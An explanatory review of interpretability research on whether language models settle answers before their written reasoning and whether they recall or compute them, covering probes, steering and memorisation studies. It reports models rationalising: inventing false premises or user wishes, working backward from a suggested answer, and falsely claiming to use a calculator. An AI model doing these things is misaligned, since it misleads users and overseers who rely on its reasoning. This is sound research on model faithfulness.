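Steps written towards a known answer may also make poor training data. After training on steps from the plain request, Qwen3-8B's score on the 2025 AIME fell from 70.0% to 33.3%. It fell only to 44.2% after training on steps from a refined version of the outline method. Much of the loss probably came from the training questions, which included little mathematics of that kind, but the difference between the two methods suggests that anchoring contributed.

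A high probabilistic score alone isn't a sign of rationalisation, because sound reasoning should also make the answer easier to predict. Trajectory anchoring is more specific, but to calculate it, researchers must show the model the answer and then remove it. They can't do that with an answer the model learned in training, unless they train a second model that never saw it.

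## Is the answer fixed before the explanation begins?

Editing a model's reasoning steps can show whether its answer depends on them, but not whether it already had an answer when it began to write, because a model can drop an early answer or reach the same one again through the steps. To look for an early answer, researchers read the model's internal activations before the first step, or stop it partway through and ask for its answer.

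### Reading an answer before the first step

Cox and colleagues built probes for five small models (1.5 to 9 billion parameters) from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. The models answered four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a conclusion follows from some premises, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport is plausible. Every prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers recorded the activations at that colon, before the model had written anything.

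They used a difference-of-means probe, which works like this:

1. Let the model answer 500 training questions with written steps, and sort the recorded activations by its final answer.
2. Average the activations in each group to get μ_yes and μ_no.
3. Subtract one from the other: w = μ_yes − μ_no. This list of numbers is a direction that leads from a typical "no" towards a typical "yes".
4. For a new question with activations x, measure how closely x points along w:

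s = (x · w) / (|x| |w|)

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If μ_yes is (3, 1) and μ_no is (1, 1), then w is (2, 0). A new question with activations (4, 1) scores 0.97 and one with (1, 2) scores 0.45, so the probe ranks the first as more likely to get a "yes".

The AUC is the chance that the probe scores a question the model went on to answer "yes" higher than one it went on to answer "no". At 0.5 the probe does no better than a coin toss, and at 1 every "yes" question scores above every "no" question. The probe predicts the model's own answer, whether or not that answer is right.

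The table gives the range across the five models, using the best layer for each. It also gives the results when the researchers replaced the written steps with dots or with steps that pointed to the opposite answer.

| Task | AUC | Average accuracy, without and with steps | Answers changed, steps removed | Answers changed, wrong steps put in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 78%, 80% | 2–14% | 52–78% |
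| Social acceptability | 0.99–1.00 | 86%, 86% | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sport | 0.81–0.96 | 72%, 82% | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 69%, 78% | 0–20% | 18–40% |

The probes' AUC was lowest on logical deduction, where written steps helped most. Cox and colleagues infer that the models work out these answers while writing. But the steps helped almost as much on the sport questions, where the probes did well, so a model can evidently lean towards an answer before it writes and still benefit from writing.

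A low AUC doesn't prove that the model had no answer available, either. In the removal test, which used only questions the models had got right, they still gave their original answers to at least 80% of the logic questions when their steps were removed. Perhaps the network works out the answer only when it has to give one, a few tokens after the point where the probe reads.

Wrong steps overturned more than half of the anachronism answers in every model, even though the probes had predicted these almost perfectly.

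### Pushing the answer the other way

A probe may pick up something that accompanies the answer without affecting it. Cox and colleagues tested whether the direction w affects the answer by steering the models. On questions that a model had answered correctly, they added a multiple of w to its activations at every token it wrote, as in Lindsey's concept injection. A positive multiple pushes the model towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no". As a control, they pushed equally hard in random directions at right angles to w.

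Steering along w flipped more answers than random pushes in every model and on every task. Strong random pushes also flipped up to about half of the answers, as expected if they reduced the model to guessing between two options. The difference was clearest in the two largest models, which random pushes disturbed less.

The steered models defended their wrong answers in two main ways. In confabulation, the model makes up a false premise from which the wrong answer follows. One steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player to support its answer that a sentence about him was plausible. In non-entailment, the premises are true but the conclusion doesn't follow. For example, one prompt described a fruit stand where limes are the cheapest fruit. The steered model repeated this, then concluded that the statement "Limes is the cheapest" was implausible.

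These clean cases were in the minority. Cox and colleagues had GPT-5-mini classify the flipped answers, then checked its consistency on a random sample of 200. GPT-5-mini had labelled 47 of these as confabulation, 40 as non-entailment and 108 as both. Answers with both faults became more common as the push got stronger, so part of the effect was probably general damage.

Non-entailment suggests that the push can change an answer without acting through the written argument. But the push was still on when the model wrote the answer, so it may have only biased the choice of the last word. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this. Stopping the push just before the answer would settle the question, but they leave that experiment for later. They also looked at which words w makes more likely. For anachronisms, these included "impossible", so w may represent a judgment about the sentence rather than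 the answer itself, with the answer following from that judgment.

The results were weaker for GPT-OSS 20B, a model trained to reason at length. Its AUC was above 0.9 only on anachronisms, and even there steering along w had barely more effect than the random pushes. Cox and colleagues suggest that such models settle most answers during the written reasoning.

Researchers can also fail to control information that they can read well. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) trained probes that successfully read the carried digits in long additions from the activations of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. He then tried to change a carry by swapping in part of the activations from a sum with the opposite carry. In 64 test cases, this produced the predicted answer 1.6% of the time at an early stage of the model's training and 12.5% at the final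 stage. The network may store carries in a more scattered form than the method assumes, or it may not use the information the probes read.

### Choosing a tool before reasoning about it

Some decisions have no answer to look up. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied how two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, decide whether to call a tool. A tool is an outside program, such as a weather service, that the model can use by writing a command. The prompt describes the available tools, and sometimes none of them suits the request.

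A probe could predict the decision before the model had written any reasoning. Its AUC was above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.90 in the other. The AUC dipped about 5% of the way into the reasoning and was close to 1 by the end. The probe's prediction before the reasoning matched its prediction at the end more than 80% of the time, so a fair number of decisions may still have changed during the reasoning.

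A score like this is easier to interpret next to the score of a classifier given only the text. If a prompt offers no tools, for example, the text is enough to predict that the model won't call one. *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies models that must choose whether to act or abstain, reports an AUC of 0.631 for a text-only baseline. A probe on the activations scored between 0.64 and 0.68 through the first three quarters of the reasoning, which wasn't a reliable improvement over the baseline. It scored 0.976 at the end, but that could partly reflect a conclusion the model had just written down.

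Esakkiraja and colleagues also steered the decision. They report that the strongest steering they tried flipped between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and benchmark. Each rate is based on 100 examples.

| | When2Call, pushed away from a tool | When2Call, pushed towards a tool | BFCL, pushed away | BFCL, pushed towards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning on | 49% | 62% | 26% | 53% |
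| Qwen3-4B, reasoning off | 18% | 29% | 20% | 27% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, reasoning on | 11% | 21% | 58% | 79% |

A direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task, of similar strength, flipped nothing.

When a user wrote "play baby Shark" and the only tool was one that set the volume, Qwen3-4B normally explained that it couldn't play songs. Under steering, it mentioned the same problem but then produced a justification for using the tool and set the volume to 100. Two other models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared the steered replies with the normal ones. They agreed on 58 cases in which Qwen3-4B had switched to calling a tool on When2Call. In 53 of them, it had invented facts or wishes that the user never expressed, and in the other five it had dismissed a stated obstacle. Steering away from a tool call more often produced long hesitation than invented reasons. The judging models had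 been given the direction of steering in each case, which may have made them more likely to label a reply a rationalisation.

Esakkiraja and colleagues present this as evidence that a decision comes first and the reasoning justifies it. The comparison between the first two rows complicates that reading. If the reasoning only justified a decision already made, turning it on shouldn't make the decision so much easier to change. The decision may have been easier to change because the researchers pushed at every token, so a model that wrote more received more pushes. The push may also have changed the reasoning, which then changed the decision. In that case, the written argument helped change the decision even though its premises were false.

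### What a reader of the text can't yet tell

If a model settles on an answer early, someone reading its reasoning may have to wait much longer to find out. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, measured this delay in two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They used multiple-choice questions from a cleaned-up version of MMLU and from GPQA-Diamond, a harder set written for graduate-level scientists. At each point in the reasoning, they tried to determine the model's eventual choice in three ways:

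- An attention probe read the activations of all the tokens so far and learned which to give most weight. Probes that read one token at a time did little better than chance.
- A forced answer cut the reasoning off and made the model choose.
- A text monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read only the words so far. It named the option that the text had settled on, or replied "N/A" if there wasn't one yet.

On MMLU, the probe and the forced answer were accurate almost from the start, long before the monitor was. On GPQA-Diamond, all three began near chance and improved together.

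To quantify this, Boppana and colleagues measured how fast the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose as the reasoning went on, and took the average difference between the two slopes. If the probe is right from the beginning, its accuracy has little room to rise while the monitor's catches up, so the slopes differ widely.

| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
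|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

So 0.417 doesn't mean the probe was 41.7 points more accurate, and 0.012 would be possible even if the probe stayed ahead throughout. The contrast is also much weaker for GPT-OSS, whose score on the hard questions was about half its score on the easy ones.

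Boppana and colleagues think the gap is largest on MMLU because most of its questions test recall, whereas GPQA-Diamond requires several steps of inference. One MMLU question asks what people meant by the term "New World Order". From the first step, the probe gave a probability of over 90% to the answer R1 eventually chose. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times while the probe's reading stayed the same. Writing out steps would not give the model more information about a definition, so it makes sense that an answer would be available immediately.

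The two sets also differ in difficulty, so the answer to an easy calculation could be ready as early as a remembered fact. On MMLU, the probe was accurate earlier in larger versions of R1. Boppana and colleagues attribute this to the greater knowledge of larger models, but larger models can also compute more without writing out the steps.

Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when it continues after the model is internally confident. The word suggests pretence, which the experiment doesn't establish. The monitor had to answer "N/A" until the text favoured an option, so the gap between the model's confidence and the monitor's answer shows only that the text hadn't yet indicated the likely answer. They offer a more ordinary explanation, that training rewards right answers and does little to discourage unnecessary text.

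Some of the apparent hesitation accompanied real uncertainty. The researchers used the monitor to mark every step where R1 backtracked, reconsidered or expressed a sudden realisation. In 215 of 522 MMLU responses, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. These responses had 0.020 such turning points per step, compared with 0.045 in the rest. On a question about Python 3, R1 first favoured an answer that would be right in Python 2, then corrected the version at step 38. The probe's reading changed at about the same point.

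A reconsideration in the text is therefore a sign that the answer may still be open, but a rough one, because confident responses also contained some. The researchers also couldn't establish whether the reconsideration or the shift in the probe's reading comes first. In R1 on MMLU, reconsiderations were twice as common after a shift, but GPQA-Diamond showed no such pattern. In GPT-OSS, reconsiderations seemed to come before the shifts. The results also depended on how many steps the researchers counted as "close".

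### Asking again after every sentence

Researchers can make a model answer at any point in its reasoning without using a probe. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this before the first sentence of reasoning and after every sentence. Qwen3-4B changed its answer on only 32% of questions, and it wrote an average of 760 more tokens after its last change.

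Those averages cover four very different tasks. Forced answers often switch to another option for a sentence or two and then switch back, so Datta and colleagues also made a separate count of only the changes that lasted.

| Task, Qwen3-4B | Answer changed at all | Answer changed and stayed changed for a while | Tokens after the last lasting change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | 2% | 1% | 856 |
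| Multiple choice | 41% | 33% | 867 |
| Writing a search query | 47% | 37% | 107 |
| Maths with a numerical answer | 81% | 77% | 1,193 |

So on the maths problems, the model usually did not start with its final answer. The overall figure of 32% is low largely because the sample includes many tool choices, which almost never changed. The token counts seem to leave out questions on which the answer never changed, since in those cases all of the reasoning would come "after" the decision. If so, the figure of 856 tokens for tool choices comes from about a dozen examples.

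An answer can also become fixed in the middle of the reasoning. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, excluded every question that a model could answer correctly without steps. For the others, they measured the model's confidence pᵢ in its forced answer after sentence i, and looked for the sentence with the largest rise:

Δᵢ = pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

The commitment boundary is the sentence where the model's confidence in its answer rises most. In GPT-OSS 20B, this rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so confidence tended to jump rather than build gradually. On average across three models, the jump came closer to the middle of the reasoning than to the end.

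Scalena and colleagues altered numbers in GPT-OSS's solutions to competition problems to check that the text before the boundary mattered more than the text after it. The model kept its answer in 61% of runs when they changed a fifth of the numbers before the boundary and left out everything after it, and in 95% when they changed a fifth of the numbers after the boundary and left the earlier text intact. Changing half of the numbers lowered these rates to 27% and 72%.

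These answers depended on written steps, but much of the text came after the answers were fixed. That later text often reads like fresh doubt or checking. A single chain of thought can thus contain steps that produced the answer, followed by a post-hoc explanation of it. Scalena and colleagues add that the later text may still be useful in ways that forcing an answer doesn't measure, such as helping with follow-up questions.

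Scalena and colleagues also found that the position of the boundary depended more on the model family than on the difficulty of the task. Gemma 4 reached it after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, and GPT-OSS after 43% to 68%. Boppana and colleagues had emphasised difficulty. The disagreement may come from the choice of questions. Scalena and colleagues removed the ones that a model could answer at once, and the difference between easy and hard questions is probably largest when those are included.

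A forced answer is what the model would say if someone interrupted it, which may differ from the answer it would give if it finished. Dalton's addition problems show how much the two can differ. Olmo could often give the right sum of two four-digit or six-digit numbers before any steps. Its forced answers got much worse after the first few lines of working and recovered only near the end. Dalton counted an answer as settled if it was right at some point and at every later one. Halfway through the working, at most 19% of answers were settled, whichever training stage wrote the steps and whichever one answered.

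The model probably didn't lose the sum and then recover it. Dalton suggests that half-finished working makes the model more likely to output a partial result, such as the digit in one column, while the information needed for the full answer may still be present. If so, forced answers can miss an early answer as well as make it look more settled than it is.

### The word about to be written

By mid-2026 there were enough of these studies for *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) to treat it as established that activations encode an answer before the reasoning starts. In November, *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) objected to a common way of interpreting probes applied during the reasoning.

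When a model weighs several candidate answers in writing, its activations just before each one must contain what it needs to produce that answer. Suppose a model working on Jack's books writes, "Could it be 120? No, 160." A probe placed just before "160" may detect only the next word, but a researcher who knows that the final answer is 160 would conclude that the model had already decided. The researcher can distinguish the two possibilities by probing just before "120", where a probe that reads the next word should find 120 and one that reads a decision should find 160.

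Han and colleagues tested this with artificial puzzles that had several possible answers. They examined the moment just before the model first named a wrong candidate, using only cases in which it had not yet named the right one. They trained two probes on the activations at that moment, one to predict the candidate about to appear and the other to predict the final answer. The chance levels differ slightly because the next candidate is always wrong, which leaves one fewer possibility.

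| | Next candidate (chance) | Final answer (chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.966 (0.234) | 0.221 (0.186) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.867 (0.244) | 0.240 (0.192) |

These figures are accuracies, not AUCs. For Qwen3.5-4B, the first probe's accuracy was 0.732 above chance and the second's was 0.035 above. The final answer became readable only when the model was about to state it. The probe's accuracy was 0.182 sixteen tokens before the answer appeared in the conclusion, 0.393 four tokens before and 0.857 one token before.

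A probe could also fail because it is too weak. To test this, Han and colleagues added an artificial signal for the final answer to the activations. Their probe detected it even at a tenth of full strength, with an accuracy of 0.317. The probe can therefore detect this kind of signal, but the network might represent the answer in a different form that the probe could miss.

Other work on step-by-step tasks is consistent with this. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) used problems such as deciding whether a count is odd or even. Probes on Qwen3-32B did no better than chance until the model had counted the last item, when their accuracy rose above 90%. On other tasks there were early signals, which the paper describes as a rough "gist" from pattern-matching. These signals were less accurate than the model's answers when it was asked to reply directly.

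Han and colleagues also report a result that goes against their own objection. They gave Qwen3-8B MMLU questions with extended reasoning on and, like Boppana and colleagues, used an attention probe over all the preceding text. They again compared the two predictions whenever the next option to appear was not the final answer. This time the final answer was much easier to predict. Its probe beat always guessing the most common letter by 0.628, and the probe for the next option beat it by 0.230.

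The final-answer probe was still 0.402 above that baseline before the model had mentioned any option. On questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's wrong answer 80% of the time and the correct answer 12% of the time, so it wasn't just computing the correct answer. The size of the gap between the two probes is less meaningful, because the final answer stays the same throughout a response, while the next option keeps changing and is therefore harder to predict.

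The researchers couldn't say why the order had reversed, because the model, the task, the moments they examined and the type of probe had all changed at once. They tried to vary the model and task separately, but the new probe for the next candidate failed to train properly on the artificial puzzles, so they had no valid comparison. They point out that a failed probe is not evidence that the information is missing.

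Han and colleagues also could not reproduce the early answers in *Reasoning Theater* with a 7-billion-parameter version of R1. Their probe's accuracy was 0.294 a quarter of the way through the reasoning, hardly better than the 0.267 from always choosing the most common letter, and reached 0.915 at the end. They recognise that this is weak evidence against *Reasoning Theater*, because their model was far smaller and their probe used only 64 tokens at a time. One of the experiment's controls also failed.

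They also tried steering, but a preliminary check failed. The push should have changed the answer as the model wrote it, but did so in none of 400 cases. In a later, exploratory test, they replaced all the activations at one layer just before a candidate's name with those from before another name. The next name changed as intended 70% of the time, but the final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases. So, at least on these puzzles, the name the model is about to write can often change without changing its final answer.

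The objection applies most directly to probes used partway through a discussion of candidate answers. Cox and colleagues and Esakkiraja and colleagues probe the activations before the reasoning begins, when the next word is seldom the answer, so the objection applies less to their work. Their probes could still be detecting a property of the question that makes one answer likely.

### Recalled, computed or only leaning

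A probe may give the same reading whether a model recalled an early answer or worked it out silently. The experiments probably include both cases. A model probably remembers the definition of "New World Order", but there are hundreds of billions of six-digit sums, and Dalton found few of his test sums in the public data from the later stages of Olmo's training. Earlier data may have included some, but the model must have computed most of the right answers it gave without writing out steps.

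The third possibility is that the model only leaned towards an answer. A reader of "Kylian Mbappe went in studs up" may feel that it sounds like football before thinking about whether it makes sense. A similar initial leaning in a model would be enough for a good AUC, since a probe only needs to rank questions correctly more often than not. Misleading steps can overturn a leaning, as they did with the anachronisms, and so can the model's own further reasoning, as in the Python question.

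Probes and forced answers can therefore help show when a model reached its answer, but not whether it recalled the answer or calculated it silently. Testing the model on altered versions of the question can help separate the two. Another approach is to look for differences between recall and calculation inside the network.

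## Do recall and computation look different inside the network?

If recall left a recognisable trace in a model's activations, researchers could use it to tell whether the model had remembered the problem about Jack's books when it answered 160. To find such a trace, they need examples of both recall and computation, but they seldom know for certain that a model recalled a particular answer. So they use stand-ins, comparing questions that a model probably saw in training with newer ones, questions about facts with questions about arithmetic, or the same model before and after further training. Their conclusions about recall depend largely on how well these stand-ins match the two processes.

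### Memorised answers in a contaminated model

Wu and colleagues attributed Qwen models' improvement on MATH-500 after training with random or wrong rewards to contamination. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) searched Qwen2.5-Math-7B for the parts of the network responsible for those gains. They treated an answer as memorised if the model got the question wrong before this training but right afterwards, and as reasoned if the model got it right both times.

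Each layer of the network has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. The researchers used three main methods to find out which parts mattered:

- Patching: copy activations from the trained model into the original one, a layer at a time, and see how much of the gain in accuracy this restores.
- Early reading, known as the logit lens: treat the activations at a middle layer as if they came from the last layer, and see which word they favour.
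- Resetting: put the original feed-forward weights (the numbers that training adjusts) back into a few layers of the trained model, and see how much accuracy it loses.

Patching the feed-forward parts restored more accuracy than patching attention. Feed-forward patching worked well from the early layers up to layer 20 and much less well from layer 21. On one MATH-500 question with the answer 4, the logit lens showed an early signal at layer 19 and a strong push towards "4" from the feed-forward part of layer 23. On another attempt at the same question, the signal at layer 19 was weaker and the model answered 3, although the later layers still pushed towards 4. Yan and colleagues conclude that layers 18 to 20 trigger the retrieval of a memorised answer and that later layers adapt to the signal.

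The resets provide a more direct test. These are the scores on the "memorised" questions from two benchmarks.

| Version of the model | MATH-500 | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 78% | 50% |
| After the further training | 98% | 88% |
| … with layers 18–20 reset | 86% | 72% |
| … with layers 21–22 reset | 92% | 78% |

Resetting these layers hardly affected the questions that the model had got right all along, so layers 18 to 20 seem to matter more for the new successes. But in the first row, the original model got 78% of the questions right, even though the researchers had selected questions that it got wrong. Many of its earlier failures were probably due to bad luck or how it was tested, so a change from wrong to right is a poor sign of recall. Some answers also changed from wrong to right on LiveMathBench, which is too new for the model to have memorised.

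Yan and colleagues then strengthened or weakened ten neurons (single units of a feed-forward part) at a time. At layer 18, strengthening them raised accuracy on the contaminated benchmarks by 4.4 points, and weakening them lowered it by 3.8. Neither change had a consistent effect on uncontaminated questions. These effects are small, and the researchers chose the neurons partly because they favoured the words of the right answer. Strengthening such neurons could help whether the model was calculating the answer or remembering it.

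In a more selective version, a probe at layer 19 first classified whether a question looked memorised, and the researchers weakened neurons only if it did. The probe flagged 79 of 128 newly correct MATH-500 answers and none of 130 questions from two newer benchmarks. Weakening the neurons made 19 of the 79 flagged answers wrong. Those 19 depended on the weakened neurons, so it is reasonable to suspect that the model had recalled them. The other 60 stayed correct, either because the model had also stored them elsewhere or because it didn't need memory to reach them.

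Yan and colleagues ran the same tests on Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, which showed no sign of having memorised the benchmarks. Patching restored almost nothing in these models, and the right answer became visible only in the last few layers. They take this as evidence that the pattern in Qwen comes from contamination. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the misleading rewards had barely improved the other two models, leaving little for patching to restore.

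### A single direction for reasoning

Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, proposed a signature that would apply to any question, leaked or not. They computed it in the same way as the difference-of-means probes for early answers, but compared types of question instead of "yes" and "no" answers:

r = μ_reasoning − μ_memory

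Here μ_reasoning is a model's average activation at the end of questions that call for reasoning, and μ_memory is the average for questions that call for a remembered fact. The reasoning questions included GSM8K and its translations. The memory questions included PopQA (a set of factual questions) and Chinese exams in the humanities. GPT-4o sorted another set, MMLU-Pro, by scoring each question from 0 (memory) to 1 (reasoning).

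In four families of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the direction r separated the two groups across subjects and languages. Questions to which GPT-4o had given higher scores tended to lie further along r, with a correlation of 0.84 in Llama 3 8B. Programming tasks, which need both remembered facts and reasoning, fell near the middle.

Hong and colleagues next steered the models by adding a multiple of r on reasoning questions and subtracting a multiple of r on memory questions. Gemma 2 9B improved from 29.2% to 44.7% on the reasoning part of MMLU-Pro and from 37.5% to 50.1% on the memory part. Most other gains were smaller, between 0.8 and 4.1 points on GSM8K and between 0.8 and 2.2 on PopQA. So the direction has some influence on the answers and isn't just a by-product of reading the question.

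The direction's name is harder to justify, because Hong and colleagues labelled each question by what it seemed to require, not by how the model answered it. The problem about Jack's books would count as a reasoning question even if the model had memorised the answer, 160. A direction found this way could represent "this is a maths problem" and still separate the two groups of questions perfectly.

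In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) measured how well wording alone separates mathematics questions from factual ones. He used a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, and 400 questions, half from mathematics benchmarks and half from factual quizzes, with similar lengths in each half. A single direction sorted them with 99.75% accuracy. A simple classifier that looked only at which words a question contained, without using the model, reached 96%. Most of what the direction appears to reveal about a model's processing is therefore available from the question's vocabulary.

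One experiment by Hong and colleagues compares questions of the same type. They steered models on GSM8K and on GSM-Symbolic, which has the same problems with new names and numbers. Steering the models away from reasoning lowered scores more on the new versions, and a small amount of steering raised scores a little on the originals. They suspect that the models had memorised some of GSM8K and could fall back on recall. But Długosz and colleagues found that the GSM-Symbolic variants contain larger numbers, so the larger drop might instead occur because any disturbance does more harm to harder arithmetic.

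To show that the direction tracks whether the model is recalling or reasoning, researchers would need a model that had memorised Jack's problem but not the altered version. Both are arithmetic problems with nearly the same words, so if the original fell on the memory side and the altered version on the reasoning side, the type of question couldn't explain the difference.

### Following one answer through the network

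Lindsey and colleagues avoid sorting questions into types by tracing how a model produces one particular answer. Their tool is the attribution graph, a diagram of the internal steps that lead from a prompt to the next token. They make one as follows:

1. Train a second, more readable network to imitate the feed-forward parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku. It has 30 million features, units that often correspond to a recognisable idea such as "Texas".
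2. Run the prompt and record which features become active. Add "error" terms to cover whatever the imitation gets wrong.
3. Calculate how strongly each feature drives the others and the final answer, then remove the connections that matter little.
4. Group similar features by hand and label them.
5. Test the resulting account by suppressing or swapping features in the original model.

In the graph for 36 + 59, one path estimates the size of the total while a parallel path finds its last digit. In the second path, one feature responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, and leads to a sum ending in 5. Lindsey and colleagues compare such features to a memorised addition table. So the model works out 95 partly by recalling small facts, as a person might recall that 6 + 9 is 15.

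The same feature was active in text with no plus sign. The model had to predict the publication year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The volume number ends in 6 and the year before the journal was founded ends in 9, so the publication year ends in 5. When the researchers swapped in the feature for 9 + 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. A link between one question and its answer could not be reused this way, so the result is good evidence of calculation.

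Recall and calculation can also contribute to the same answer. For the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph has both the two-step path through Texas and direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin". We would expect the direct path if the model had often seen the two cities together. The model may therefore have partly recalled "Austin" and partly worked it out, depending on how much each path contributed.

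Graphs can also expose steps that a model has worked out backward from an answer. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, and told it that the user had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. Claude can't compute that cosine directly. It wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, and the graph showed that it had got this number by dividing the suggested 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, Claude's steps changed to reach the new one.

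When no answer was suggested, Claude claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation. For the square root of 0.64, the graph showed a real calculation, and suggesting a wrong answer didn't change the result. The written steps could look equally plausible in all three cases, but the graph showed that they were produced in quite different ways.

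These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The graphs also take the model's attention as given, so they show that the suggested 4 influenced the cosine but not why the model attended to it. In the cosine examples, the researchers had a clear idea of what they might find before they looked.

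A graph is therefore better at showing that a calculation happened than at showing that none did. Lindsey and colleagues couldn't rule out hidden computation even in the calculator example. If the graph for Jack's problem had a path through 960, and changing the 960 feature changed the answer, that would be strong evidence that the model had calculated. A graph with only a direct path to 160 would suggest recall, but the calculation could be in the part the graph leaves out.

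### Recalled and calculated steps in one explanation

The tokens in a chain of thought may have different origins. *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* examines them individually, using OLMo 2 13B because its training data is public. For each token, the researchers take the model's 20 most likely candidates and count how often each appears with the relevant words in the training data. They then measure how closely the model's ranking of the candidates matches the ranking by frequency. A score of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

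They calculate this score for three sets of words: those immediately before the token, those earlier in the model's own answer, and those in the question. In one example, the model had to count how often "pitanga", a fruit, appeared in a list. It went through the list item by item and then wrongly wrote that the word appeared 5 times. The 5 had a score of 0.81 for the words just before it, 0.24 for words earlier in the answer and 0.03 for the question. "Appearing 5" is a common phrase in the training data, and the model seems to have completed the phrase rather than used its count.

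Across the tasks, the most common source of errors was the words immediately before a token, which had the strongest influence on up to 67% of wrong tokens. A model can thus copy the items of a list correctly, produce the total by completing a familiar phrase, and present both as one piece of reasoning.

A high score doesn't prove that a token was recalled. After "12 × 80 =", a model that calculates correctly will favour 960, and 960 is also probably the most common continuation in the training data. The score is more informative for errors, where the familiar continuation and the correct one differ. It detects memory for phrases and associations but not a stored link between a whole question and its answer.

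The same study's accuracy figures show that writing out steps can interfere with recall. The model capitalised 87.5% of real book titles correctly when it answered directly, but only 26.7% when it wrote out steps. When the task was to capitalise the last word instead, which is not how titles normally appear, steps raised accuracy slightly, from 47.8% to 53.1%. The researchers think that the model simply remembered the well-known titles and that writing out steps gave it more chances to make a mistake.

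### Tracing an answer to its training data

Researchers can look for the documents a memory came from instead of looking for signs of memory in the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, describes two main approaches. OLMoTrace searches the training data for the longest passages that match the model's reply word for word. Gradient-based methods estimate how the model's parameters, and so its answers, would have changed if a given document had counted for more or less in training.

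The second approach could in principle separate recall from the use of a learned method. If the documents with the most influence on "160" were copies of Jack's problem, that would suggest recall. If they were many different problems about stacks and pages, none with that answer, the model would more likely have learned a solution template. A verbatim match can't separate the two, because it shows that the text was available but not that the model used it. The influence figures are estimates, because retraining a large model without each document in turn would be too expensive. Both approaches also require access to the training data.

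A complete archive of documents would not contain everything a model remembers. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, found that models also learn from false statements they make during reinforcement learning. The reward depends only on the final answer, so training also reinforces any false statements that come before a correct answer. In their example, a model writes that Mount Everest is in Arizona, corrects itself, and then correctly answers "Mount Everest."

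Researchers trained six models on factual questions and turned false statements from the models' replies into multiple-choice questions. After training rewarded a reply containing a false statement, the models were 4.83 percentage points more likely to choose that statement, compared with a rise of 0.17 points for false statements from replies not used in training. Retracting a statement made almost no difference on the one dataset where the researchers could test this. In every model, the rise for retracted statements was within 0.18 points of the rise for the others.

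The models also gave these false statements a higher probability as free text, which matters because a model might choose a statement from a list that it wouldn't volunteer. A statement learned this way can be a real memory even though its only source is the model's own outputs during training. A model could learn a wrong intermediate step in a maths problem the same way, though Atmakuru and Goyal tested only factual questions.

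### New models and new questions

No signature found so far has a fixed place in the network. The finding by Yan and colleagues carried over to a smaller Qwen2.5-Math model, where resetting layers 18 to 20 cut accuracy on 38 "memorised" questions from 39.5% to 2.6%. It carried over only partly to the newer Qwen3-8B, which also seemed to have memorised MATH-500. The logit lens showed a similar rise, dip and second rise, but patching gave results more like Llama's, and the feed-forward parts changed most around layer 33 instead of 21. In their main text, the researchers claim only that the mechanism recurs within the Qwen2.5 family, but in the appendices they call it a systematic property of Qwen models. The mixed results for Qwen3-8B don't support that broader claim.

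Studies of memorised text, rather than answers, suggest the same thing. In *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, Chen, Han and Miyao (2026) compared 20 models from six families with known training data. They disabled attention heads, the units that make up the attention part of a layer, to find which ones a model needed to recite a passage. The layout of these heads was similar within a family but differed between families.

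*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) reports that a probe trained on some memorised passages also worked on others in three very different models, from Pythia with 70 million parameters to Mistral with 7 billion, although the best depth for the probe varied. One of its controls measured how well a probe could tell passages apart for reasons unrelated to memory. In Mistral's middle layers, these reasons alone gave an accuracy of about 80%, which a study without this control would have counted as detecting memorisation.

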